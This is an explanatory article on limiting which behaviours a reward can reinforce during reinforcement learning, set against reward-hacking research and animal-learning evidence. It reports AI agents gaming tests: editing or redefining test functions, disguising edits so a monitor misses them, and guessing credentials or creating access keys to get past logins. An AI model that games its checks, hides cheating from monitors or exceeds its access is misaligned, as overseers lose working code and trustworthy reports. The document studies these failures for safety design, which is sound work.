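# Limiting Which Behaviours a Reward Can Reinforce, as a Safety Design

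## What it means to limit what a reward can reinforce

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning rule changes the system so that behaviour followed by high reward becomes more likely. Making a behaviour more likely in this way is called reinforcing it. The method produced the programs that beat champions at Go and poker, and developers now use it to teach mathematics and coding to large language models already trained on internet text.

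The reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which could lead it to hide things in the wrong cabinets. The reduction in visible clutter is the proxy reward, the quantity that training uses. The true objective is a tidy house, and usually nobody can measure the true objective during training.

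A designer can write a better reward, or leave the reward alone and restrict which behaviours it can strengthen. The designer can take an action away from the system, stop the action from having its effect, leave some attempts out of the learning, or confine the resulting change to a part of the system that can be deleted later. Any such restriction is a limit. A penalty, by contrast, is a deduction from the reward when unwanted behaviour occurs.

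### The policy-gradient update

The thing that training changes is the policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that gives each available action a probability in each situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far and an action is the next word or word fragment, though one can also treat a whole command as a single action. A complete attempt at a task is an episode. Many training methods build on one formula, the policy-gradient update:

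$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, the numerical weights of the network, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change training makes to them. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small positive number that scales this change. The sum runs over the steps $t$ of the episode. At each step, $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the action the policy took, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to that action. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes as the parameter increases. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient makes the action more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The update makes the action more likely if $A_t$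 is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Most of the experiments below use a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several attempts at the same task and calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the usual version, every step of an attempt receives the same advantage, whether or not it was useful.

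The formula sums only over actions the policy took, so a behaviour has to happen at least once before a reward can reinforce it. The formula also has no term for how the reward came about.

### A coding agent that can edit its tests

Suppose a coding agent earns its reward when a set of tests passes, and it can edit the test files. It can earn full reward either by fixing the program or by changing the tests so that anything passes.

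Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a working version of this. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, medium and hard programming problems, with 3.0 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The environment had a loophole (a feature of the task or its grading that makes cheating possible) that let the model's answer redefine the function that runs the tests. They didn't prompt the model to use the loophole or fine-tune it on examples, but every run without a safeguard ended in what they count as reward hacking, which mostly means more cheating answers than correct ones.

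Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists reward gaming, reward overoptimization and specification gaming among the other terms for it or closely related concepts.

The way the advantage is calculated explains why a hack spreads once it has appeared. On a hard problem most attempts fail, so a rare pass scores far above the group's average and is strongly reinforced, whether or not it is honest. When honest solutions are common, a hacked pass is closer to the average and is reinforced less. Consistent with this, when Wong and colleagues mixed in easier problems, raising the share of problems the untrained model solved from 20% to 49%, the share of unprotected runs that turned to hacking fell from 100% to 60%. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models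 to misbehave* reports that models similarly found some exploits by chance, were rewarded for them and then used them more.

### Four places where a limit can act

Adding two switches to the formula makes the options visible:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t m_t \odot \big( c_t \, A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \big)$$

The switch $c_t$ is 0 or 1 and controls whether step $t$ receives credit. The switch $m_t$ is a list with a 0 or 1 for each parameter, and controls which parameters the step may change. The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Ordinary training sets every switch to 1.

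A limit can act on the choice itself, through $\pi_\theta$. For each situation, an action mask sets the probability of certain actions to zero before the policy chooses. An agent with no "edit the tests" action never edits the tests, so the sum never contains such a step. This works only if the unwanted behaviour corresponds to an action someone can name. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the cheat is a few lines inside an ordinary answer, and no single word fragment amounts to cheating.

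A limit can also act after the agent has chosen an action. The agent issues the edit, and something between the agent and the score blocks or undoes it. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents across mixed tasks, describes isolating and restoring protected test files so that an agent's changes could not affect the final score. A shield, which uses a model of the environment to block actions that could lead to an unsafe state, is another example. The attempted edit remains in the sum, but it no longer produces a pass, so its advantage falls even though the reward rule hasn't changed.

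The switch $c_t$ controls whether behaviour gets credit for a reward. In screening, a monitor (a classifier or language model) flags episodes that contain unwanted behaviour, such as editing the tests, and training excludes them. The agent still earned the reward in those episodes, but they don't affect the update. A finer version withholds credit from particular words or steps.

The switch $m_t$ applies to the parameters. Choosing which parameters each training example may update is called gradient routing. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They add two sets of new neurons to a language model. Flagged episodes change only one of these sets, which the researchers delete after training. The coding agent still learns to edit tests, but the deletion is meant to remove that skill. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward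 Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) instead limits the update by projecting it onto directions in parameter space that come from clean training.

### How a limit differs from a penalty

Suppose a model makes four attempts at one problem. The first solves it. The second edits the tests openly, and the monitor flags it. The third edits the tests but disguises the edits, and the monitor misses it. The fourth fails. Neither cheating attempt contains a working program. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and the penalty cancels the reward of a flagged attempt. Under GRPO's rule, the advantages are as follows.

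| Treatment | Honest solution | Open edit | Disguised edit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Penalty | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Action mask on edits | +1.00 | cannot occur | cannot occur | −1.00 |
| Tests restored before scoring | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Screening | +0.71 | no update | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| Gradient routing | +0.58 | +0.58, in the removable part only | +0.58 | −1.73 |

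Under the penalty, the disguised edit does exactly as well as the honest solution, while the update makes the open edit less likely, so the penalty trains the model to disguise its edits. Screening shrinks the gap between the two kinds of edit from 2.00 to 0.71 but doesn't close it. Routing closes the gap because both edits keep the same advantage, but on this arithmetic the disguised edit also changes the part of the model that is kept. Only the mask and the restored tests work against an edit nobody notices.

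Experiments support the concern about penalties. When Wong and colleagues penalised whatever a language-model judge flagged, most runs still ended in hacking. The hacks also looked different, with the share that included a block of explanation after the code rising from 5% to 29%. Ward and colleagues used an arithmetic game in which the model returns both a solution and the test that checks it. They designed their monitor to recognise only tests that pass trivially. A penalty eliminated those tests, but the model learned instead to delete the check that each number is used only once, which it did in about 26% of episodes. Penalties of other sizes had similar results. With gradient routing and the same monitor, hacking of every type fell almost to zero, which is better than the table would predict.

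Penalties do sometimes work, however. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent using a detector that looked at what the code did when it ran. Over the whole of training, hacks made up 36.9% of episodes with no safeguard, 0.14% with a penalty and 0.23% with flagged episodes dropped. When the penalty was instead based on a language model's reading of the agent's full output, including its reasoning, the rate was 39.6%, higher than with no safeguard. *hacktrace* (2026) reports that a penalty driven by a detector fitted to the internal states of the model being trained cut cheating among passing answers from 95.9% to 4.0%. Much of the apparent difference between penalties and limits therefore comes from how hard the detector is to fool.

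Penalties and screening differ in two ways even when the detector is fairly good. If the detector wrongly flags an honest solution, a penalty trains the policy away from correct work, whereas screening only wastes the episode. A penalty also undermines the evidence a developer would use to judge whether it worked. By the end of the penalised runs in the arithmetic game, the monitor no longer flagged anything, and as Ward and colleagues point out, a practitioner could have concluded that the policy was free of hacks.

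Limits that act on the environment cover only the routes someone thought of. The agents in *Maco-RL* also copied finished fixes out of the project's version history, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes agents that downloaded published fixes from the network. Read-only tests would not have prevented either behaviour.

### Why hacking matters now

An agent that cheats on its tests delivers bad code, but the larger concern is that training which rewards cheating may also strengthen other unwanted behaviours. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, found that models which learn to hack rewards can become misaligned more broadly, with deceptive habits that carry over to other tasks. Wong and colleagues caution that earlier set-ups, including MacDiarmid and colleagues', had to prime the model to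 hack, and that priming may affect how well the results transfer.

Laboratories have encountered this problem in their own training runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes tasks in which the model operated a computer through its screen. A small fraction opened on a login page without supplying a password. The training rewarded guessing common credentials and, in more extreme cases, creating new access keys to get around the login. In test environments that had not shown this fault during training, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess credentials every time and attempted more serious hacks in around 20% of episodes. An audit then found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible.

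The figures for coding are more reassuring. In one large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes. Attempts were far more common, at 20% to 28% of episodes for the recent models Anthropic compared on shared environments. A rule like GRPO's can reinforce even a failed attempt if the episode succeeds by other means, because the attempt shares in the episode's advantage. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports quick tests, which it describes as very tentative, of a newer model released in November. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark where the next-best model cheated about 30% of the time, but it still exploited a weak grader.

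Creating access keys may also involve power-seeking, a second behaviour that limits are supposed to restrain. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep options, resources or freedom from shutdown because they help with many goals. A model that creates a key to finish one task has hacked a reward and also expanded its own access. Whether that is power-seeking depends on why the model did it, which can't be determined from rates of credential guessing. Anthropic examined rare cases of these models getting around restrictions in internal use and judged that they were trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal.

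### The designer's questions

Someone who wants to limit the coding agent first has to decide which behaviours to rule out, such as editing test files, writing anything outside the source folder, or using a credential that nobody supplied. Making that choice precisely depends on a formal account of when a proxy reward can be hacked. The next decision is whether the limit should make a behaviour impossible or only slow to learn. Animals offer evidence on the effects of each option, because they are born ready to learn some associations quickly and others hardly at all.

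Choosing where the limit acts makes sense only after that. It can act on the available actions, their effects, the credit, or the parameters. For language-model agents, limiting effects largely means limiting what happens to tools and files, where real incidents have already occurred. Once the limit is built, the remaining questions are whether it reduces power-seeking or only the particular hack it was aimed at, and how much it lowers performance on the true objective. For example, blocking an agent's access to test files keeps it from cheating with them, but also keeps it from adding the new tests an honest programmer would have written.

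## Deciding which behaviours to rule out

The designer of the coding agent has to rule out enough behaviours that no hack remains for the reward to reinforce, while still leaving the agent able to do its job. The aim is to leave a set of behaviours in which a higher proxy reward never comes with a worse result. The existing theory on when such a set exists is not very encouraging.

### When two rewards are hackable

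Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Treat the true objective as a reward too. Write $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the true objective, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for its average total under the proxy. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies. The two rewards are hackable on $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

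$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable on $\Pi$. The definition covers every pair of policies, including mediocre ones, because Skalse and colleagues did not want to assume that training finds the best policy or passes through any particular sequence of policies.

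Two kinds of unhackable proxy are of little use. A trivial reward gives every policy in the set the same score, so it provides no basis for preferring one to another. An equivalent reward ranks all the policies exactly as the true objective does, but the designer couldn't write down a reward that does this. The theory concerns whether an unhackable proxy can be neither trivial nor equivalent.

### An example with four behaviours

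Suppose the coding agent's proxy reward combines test results with a grader's marks for thoroughness. The scores below are invented.

| Behaviour | True objective | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: fixes the bug | 6 | 6 |
| Weak: fixes part of the bug | 2 | 2 |
| Hack: edits the tests | 0 | 9 |
| Padded: fixes the bug, then adds needless code that impresses the grader | 5 | 7 |

If the only behaviours are honest, weak and hack, the rewards are hackable, because moving from honest to hack raises the proxy from 6 to 9 and lowers the true objective from 6 to 0.

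Once the hack is removed, both rewards are higher for honest than for weak. The agent can also mix the two, choosing honest with probability $p$ and weak otherwise. Both average rewards then equal $2 + 4p$, so the two rewards give the same ranking of all these infinitely many policies.

Permitting the padded behaviour breaks the agreement between the proxy and the true objective, because moving from honest to padded raises the proxy from 6 to 7 but lowers the true objective from 6 to 5. This does much less damage than editing tests, but training still pushes the agent away from the best behaviour.

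When an agent can mix behaviours, the proxy has to get the spacing between scores right as well as the order. For instance, cutting the padded behaviour's proxy score to 5.5 would make the proxy rank honest first, padded second and weak last, as the true objective does. But an agent that is honest 80% of the time and weak 20% of the time averages 5.2 on both measures, so it is truly better than padding (5.2 against 5) yet has a lower proxy score (5.2 against 5.5). Only a proxy score of exactly 5 for padding removes every conflict of this kind.

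### Why large sets of policies leave no middle ground

The same reasoning works in general. Suppose first that an agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode to choose which plan to follow throughout. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial, then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Let $\pi_\lambda$ follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. Both scores rise linearly as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, so we can measure any other policy against these mixtures.

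Any policy $\pi$ has the same true score as the mixture at some $\lambda = \alpha$, and the same proxy score as the mixture at some $\lambda = \beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than $\pi$ on one reward and lower on the other, which would make the rewards hackable. If the rewards are unhackable, then, $\alpha$ must equal $\beta$ for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. In the example, padding with a proxy score of 5.5 has $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.875$, and the 80% mixture lies between them.

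The argument needs more work for ordinary policies, which choose each action from the current situation alone and so can't depend on an earlier coin toss. In a corridor, an agent that tosses a coin once to choose between "always left" and "always right" ends up at one end, while an agent that tosses it at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues therefore describe each policy by its visit counts, meaning the average number of times it takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. A policy's score is the sum of each reward multiplied by the matching visit count, so scores are linear in visit counts even though they aren't linear in action probabilities.

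Their Theorem 1 applies to any set that contains an open set of policies. Roughly, a set is open if a small enough change to the action probabilities of any policy in it always gives another policy in the set. On any set the theorem covers, two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. For each reward, the policies that score the same as a given policy in the open set form a flat surface in the space of visit counts. If the two rewards had different surfaces, some nearby policy would score higher on one reward and lower on the other, which unhackability rules out. So the surfaces must coincide, and because both rewards are linear in visit counts, they rank policies the same way across the whole set.

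The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best score contains an open set. So does the set of policies that put at least some high share of their probability, such as 99%, on one action in every situation.

An action mask doesn't avoid it either. If the agent still has two permitted commands in some situation, it can choose between them with any probability, and Theorem 1 applies again to the smaller environment. Removing the hack worked in the example only because the proxy was exactly right about the two remaining behaviours.

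Strictly speaking, Theorem 1 does not cover language models. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent form a thin slice of all policies and contain no open set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem differently, and part of that proof does apply to language models. At any policy, each of the two scores has a gradient, the direction of change that raises it fastest. If both gradients are non-zero and point in different directions, some small step raises one score and lowers the other. This is true whether the step changes action probabilities or a network's parameters.

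### What a finite set of policies allows

The situation is better when only finitely many policies are possible. A developer who trains five models and releases the one with the highest score is choosing from a finite set. Policies that never randomise also form a finite set if there are finitely many situations and actions.

Skalse and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that a finite set of policies always has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to the true objective but not equivalent to it. As first published, the theorem required only that two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this isn't enough and adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so the original statement fails when only two policies remain. In that case, a proxy that ranks the two correctly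 is equivalent to the true objective, one that ranks them backwards is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial.

The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every comparison between policies. A comparison must pass through a tie before it reverses, so the proof stops at the first tie. The reward at that point gives equal value to two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it reverses no comparison. The corrected condition ensures that some path from the true reward to its negative avoids rewards that tie all policies at once.

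Skalse and colleagues' paper gives the example of a robot that chooses which rooms to clean. The attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable over the eight possible choices. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, a proxy can leave things out and still be unhackable if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

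Even the safe version fails if the robot can randomise. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten. This policy scores 0.9 on the attic-and-bedroom proxy and is worth 1.9 to the owner. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy score to 1 but cuts the value to the owner by almost half, to 1.

Theorem 2 is also weaker than a designer might want, because it guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that the designer's proxy is safe. The proof constructs a safe proxy from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have. The safe proxies may not be convenient, either. In an environment with two situations and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found a ranking of the four non-randomising policies for which a proxy could rank the bottom two equally, but no non-trivial proxy could rank the middle two equally and leave the rest of the ranking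 intact.

### How much the strict definition matters

A hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and the true reward alike. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot could in principle solve climate change while scoring badly on dishes, even though it would never discover that behaviour in training. They also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who wrote imperfect proxies by hand for a range of environments and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that a single score can rank outcomes perfectly for a particular task even though it leaves out much of what people care about.

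The four-behaviour example suggests that a weaker condition is often enough, namely that no permitted behaviour has a higher proxy score than the intended one. When padding has a proxy score of 5.5, the proxy misranks some mixtures, but honest work still scores highest, so training that reaches the highest score produces honest work. When padding scores 7, successful training produces padding. A designer can therefore look first for permitted behaviours that outscore the intended one. In a single choice like this one, mixtures need no separate check, because an average can't exceed the highest score among its parts.

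The weaker condition depends on training finding the highest-reward behaviour, so an agent that never discovers the honest fix may settle on padding even at 5.5. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rose together for a while before the true reward collapsed, so a proxy that has worked so far may still fail once the agent improves.

### When the designer misjudges consequences

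So far, only the reward has been wrong. A designer who rules out behaviours by predicting their consequences can also be wrong about the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies this case, and calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its main result, which matches Theorem 1, is that on any set of policies containing an open set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score.

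Theorem 2 has no such counterpart. The paper gives a finite set of three policies that satisfies the corrected condition but still has no useful middle ground, because the three have the same ranking under every possible model of that environment. This example rules out a general guarantee like Theorem 2's for rewards, but it isn't evidence that finite sets are dangerous, because exploitation can't happen in it.

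More useful to a designer is the paper's bound on how far ahead an imperfect model can be trusted. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any single step, measured as the most probability they assign differently. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of reversal the designer will tolerate. No two policies can be reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ under both models as long as the planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

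$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With a tolerance of 1 and a model that is off by at most 1% per step, the horizon is 11 steps. A model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101. If an agent runs for hundreds of steps, its designer would need a very accurate model to rely on this guarantee. But the bound describes the worst case, and the reversals in a given environment may be much smaller.

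### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A designer can either list what the agent must not do and allow the rest, or list what it may do and block the rest. Writing each list requires different knowledge.

To write a complete forbidden list, the designer has to know every behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without doing the job, including behaviours no one has seen yet, and designers rarely do. Dharna and colleagues observe that people leave many constraints implicit because they expect a system to approach a task as a human would. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding team learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalised leaving it. Later the seekers learned to exploit the physics simulator to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to exploit it to push ramps out through the enclosing walls. StarCraft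 agents rewarded for doing damage let enemy shields regenerate so they could damage the shields again. After researchers fixed that, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

The items on a forbidden list also need clear definitions. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines test manipulation as modifying, deleting or narrowing a test, whatever the outcome. A rule like this is easy to state to an agent and to check, but it also catches some episodes in which the agent changed the tests and still produced a correct answer.

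A definition can also be too narrow and leave out behaviour that should be forbidden. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares two definitions of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The broad one covers any sycophancy that has nothing to do with the truth. The narrow one covers only sorting users by how much they trust the system and then answering each group differently. The researchers wanted the narrow definition because it gives more consistent measurements, but it would leave ordinary flattery allowed if used in a list of forbidden behaviours.

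To write a permitted list, the designer has to know what honest work on the task involves and be confident that the proxy ranks everything on the list properly, but doesn't have to imagine every possible cheat. Computer security has long favoured permitted lists because omissions from them are easier to notice. An agent gets stuck if a needed action is missing from the permitted list, whereas a hack left off a forbidden list raises the score and looks like progress.

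A list of permitted behaviours can exclude good solutions that nobody thought of. Dharna and colleagues describe a standard benchmark for simulated walking robots that ends a trial when the robot's torso drops too low. The rule reduces computing time and makes learning easier. When researchers removed it, the robot dropped to the ground and propelled itself with its hips, its feet barely touching the floor. Whether the rule had excluded a good solution depends on whether the designer wanted the robot to walk or just to move.

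A list of permitted actions also doesn't limit how the agent combines them. Suppose the coding agent may read any file but write only in the source folder. An honest programmer needs both permissions, but together they also let the agent read the expected answers from the tests and write them into the program. The escalation-channels study records this as a hack, even though its rules allow agents to read the tests.

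Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this into an argument for giving agents few tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one thing to evaluate, and that some fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs of tools adds another. With $T$ tools, the number of things to evaluate is then at least

$$T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

If every pair matters ($\alpha = 1$), five tools give 15 things to evaluate and twenty tools give 210. A team that can run three checks per tool covers all 15 with five tools, but only 60 of the 210 with twenty. Wang and Huang assume this growth rather than measure it, and a single end-to-end test may exercise many pairs at once. Still, the argument is a reason to leave a tool off the permitted list unless the task needs it.

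Some designers use a trained classifier to determine which behaviours are permitted, but the classifier can be wrong, just as the reward can. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines systems that generate several answers and choose the one with the highest reward among those that pass a learned safety score. Some unsafe answers pass because the classifier wrongly classifies them as safe. The system is more likely to pick one of these if the model produces them often and the reward scores them highly. The classifier's mistakes therefore matter most where the proxy reward is also too high.

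For the coding agent, a short list of permitted actions is a sensible start: reading the source code, writing in the source folder, and running the tests without seeing the expected answers. A few prohibitions can then cover known misuses of those permissions. But no list of actions can separate padding from honest work, because padding consists entirely of ordinary writing in the source folder.

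For behaviours like padding, the designer has to improve the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to add to it. People compare episodes from the trained policy with episodes from a safe reference policy. Where the proxy ranks the two episodes differently, the method favours lowering the score of the episode they disliked over raising the score of the one they preferred. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it matched or beat every alternative tested and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. In the four-behaviour example, a correction that lowered padding from 7 to anything below 6 would make honest work score highest again. This would work only if the people making the comparisons could tell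 that the padded program was worse, and the grader in the example could not.

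## Deciding how firm the limit should be: evidence from animal learning

Once the designer of the coding agent has listed the behaviours to rule out, they decide how firmly to limit each one. An absolute limit makes a behaviour impossible, or keeps reward from ever strengthening it. Under a graded limit, the agent learns the behaviour more slowly or chooses it less often, but enough reward can still overcome the limit. When the limit applies to credit, an absolute limit sets the switch $c_t$ to 0, and a graded one sets it to a fraction such as 0.1.

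Most of what we know about graded limits comes from animals, which learn from reward and punishment. Experiments have shown that species are born ready to learn some connections between signals and outcomes quickly and others hardly at all, which psychologists call prepared learning. Before these experiments, in the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists assumed that an animal could learn any such connection with enough repetitions.

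### What rats learn from illness and from shock

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats water sweetened with saccharin. Whenever a rat licked the spout, a light flashed and a noise sounded. Some rats then received an electric shock, while radiation or a toxin made others nauseous. Garcia and Koelling later tested the taste separately from the light and noise. Rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste but still drank the "bright, noisy" water, while shocked rats did the opposite.

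The rats must have been readier to learn some pairings of cue and outcome than others. The experiment is persuasive because it rules out two simpler explanations. Taste can't simply have been easier to notice, because the shocked rats didn't avoid it, and illness can't simply have been the stronger punishment, because the ill rats didn't avoid the light and noise.

Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper. The team repeated the experiment with hungry rats, using the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues. Shock made the rats avoid the size but not the taste, and illness had the reverse effect. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a history of this research, points out that the 1966 experiment lacked important controls. Illness might, for instance, make a rat wary of strong tastes in general, whatever it had drunk beforehand. Later experiments added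 these controls, though only one laboratory took up the problem.

The rat's bias is a limit on credit, in the sense used for the coding agent. A rat that falls ill has recently seen, heard and tasted many things, but the illness mainly changes its response to tastes. The bias also makes learning so fast that a single pairing of a new taste with illness can be enough, even when hours pass between them. Researchers have not found learning across delays of four to six hours in other situations.

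The limit does harm when something other than food causes the illness. Chemotherapy makes many cancer patients nauseous, and they can develop aversions to whatever they ate beforehand. Knowing that the drug caused the nausea doesn't remove the aversion. Common vampire bats, unlike closely related bats, don't learn taste aversions. They live entirely on blood, so an aversion to it would probably do them more harm than good.

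### A scale from prepared to contraprepared

In a 1970 review, the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed placing associations on a scale by how easily an animal learns them. Looking back on that review, Seligman (1980) describes animals as prepared by evolution to associate certain events, unprepared for other associations and contraprepared for still others. The table compares the scale with some loose counterparts in training a policy.

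| Position | Experience needed | Animal example | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | One or a few pairings | A rat avoids a taste after one illness | Extra credit, $c_t$ above 1 |
| Unprepared | Repeated pairings | A dog salivates at a bell that precedes food | Ordinary credit, $c_t = 1$ |
| Contraprepared | Very many pairings, sometimes without success | A rat avoids a taste after shocks | Reduced credit, such as $c_t = 0.1$ |
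| Beyond the scale | No amount is enough | None needed for the theory | No credit, or an action mask |

The scale describes how much experience an animal needs to learn an association, but doesn't explain why. Seligman suggested that different mechanisms may operate at different points on the scale. An animal that fails to perform for a reward may not have learned the connection between the behaviour and the reward, or may have learned it but still not act on it. A designer would want to know whether a limit had prevented the learning or only the behaviour.

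### Actions that food hardly strengthens

Sara Shettleworth's experiments with golden hamsters help to separate these possibilities. In work published in 1975, she gave hungry hamsters food for one chosen action in an unfamiliar open area. Digging, scrabbling at a wall and rearing on the hind legs increased, while face washing, scratching with a hind leg and scent marking changed little or not at all. But hunger and unfamiliar surroundings both suppress face washing, so the conditions of the experiment might have produced the difference.

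Shettleworth (1978), in *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*, tested this with well-fed animals in their home cages. Each of twelve hamsters could earn sunflower seeds for either rearing, scrabbling or face washing, at roughly one seed per second of the action. Rearing and scrabbling rose sharply at once, and hamsters rewarded for them routinely collected 90 to 100 or more seeds in a 20-minute session, even as the time required per seed increased. Face washing rose only slightly and gradually. When the reward was strips of nest paper, the rearing and scrabbling groups generally averaged 50 or more strips per session, while the washing group always averaged fewer than 5.

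A low starting rate doesn't explain why reward failed to increase washing, because washing and scrabbling began at similar rates in the seed experiment. Shettleworth also sprayed five hamsters with water, which made them wash much more often. Rewarding them with nest paper still didn't clearly increase the total amount of washing.

However, the seed-rewarded hamsters had apparently learned something. Their bouts of washing became shorter, and most of the hamsters made many washing movements lasting less than a second while standing near the feeder. Shettleworth proposes that they had connected washing with food, but that expecting food then interrupted the washing. The results don't show whether washing is also harder to connect with food.

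A low rate of a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that reward has taught the learner nothing about it. This is a problem for a designer if the limit applies only during training, because the behaviour might return once the limit is gone.

In separate experiments, Shettleworth found that punishment affected face washing and scrabbling more than it affected rearing, so face washing is not simply hard to change. How easily an action changes depends on the consequence that follows it, so testing one kind of reward may reveal little about another.

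### When inborn behaviour overrides reward

The hamsters' bias mostly slowed learning. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, found that inborn behaviour could also undo training that had already succeeded. Their paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) drew on work with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species.

In one exhibit, pigs carried large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually earning food after four or five coins. They learned quickly and at first carried the coins straight to the bank. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food for the day.

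A raccoon trained to put coins in a box had similar trouble. It managed one coin after some hesitation, but with two it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no reward. Raccoons handle food such as crayfish in much the same way, and pigs root in the ground for food. Breland and Breland called this pattern instinctive drift, in which learned behaviour gradually gives way to strong inborn behaviour that resembles it, even when this delays or prevents the reward.

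Making the animals hungrier increased the drift, presumably because hunger strengthens inborn feeding behaviour as well as the desire for the reward. If a built-in tendency displaces trained behaviour despite the reward, a designer can't assume that a larger reward will restore the trained behaviour.

Drift could also stay hidden until the task changed. Breland and Breland trained chickens to peck toy-filled capsules off a slide, starting with capsules that lay still. About 20% of the chickens failed because they grabbed the capsules, dragged them into the cage and pounded them on the floor. This behaviour nearly always began after the capsules started rolling towards the birds.

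These are striking cases from a commercial business, chosen "more or less at random", with no comparison groups. Most chickens learned the capsule task. Small changes to a task could also avoid the problem. For example, the Brelands had raccoons put a basketball through a hoop, which didn't set off the rubbing. The cases show that inborn behaviour can override rewarded behaviour, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

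### The dispute over prepared fear in people

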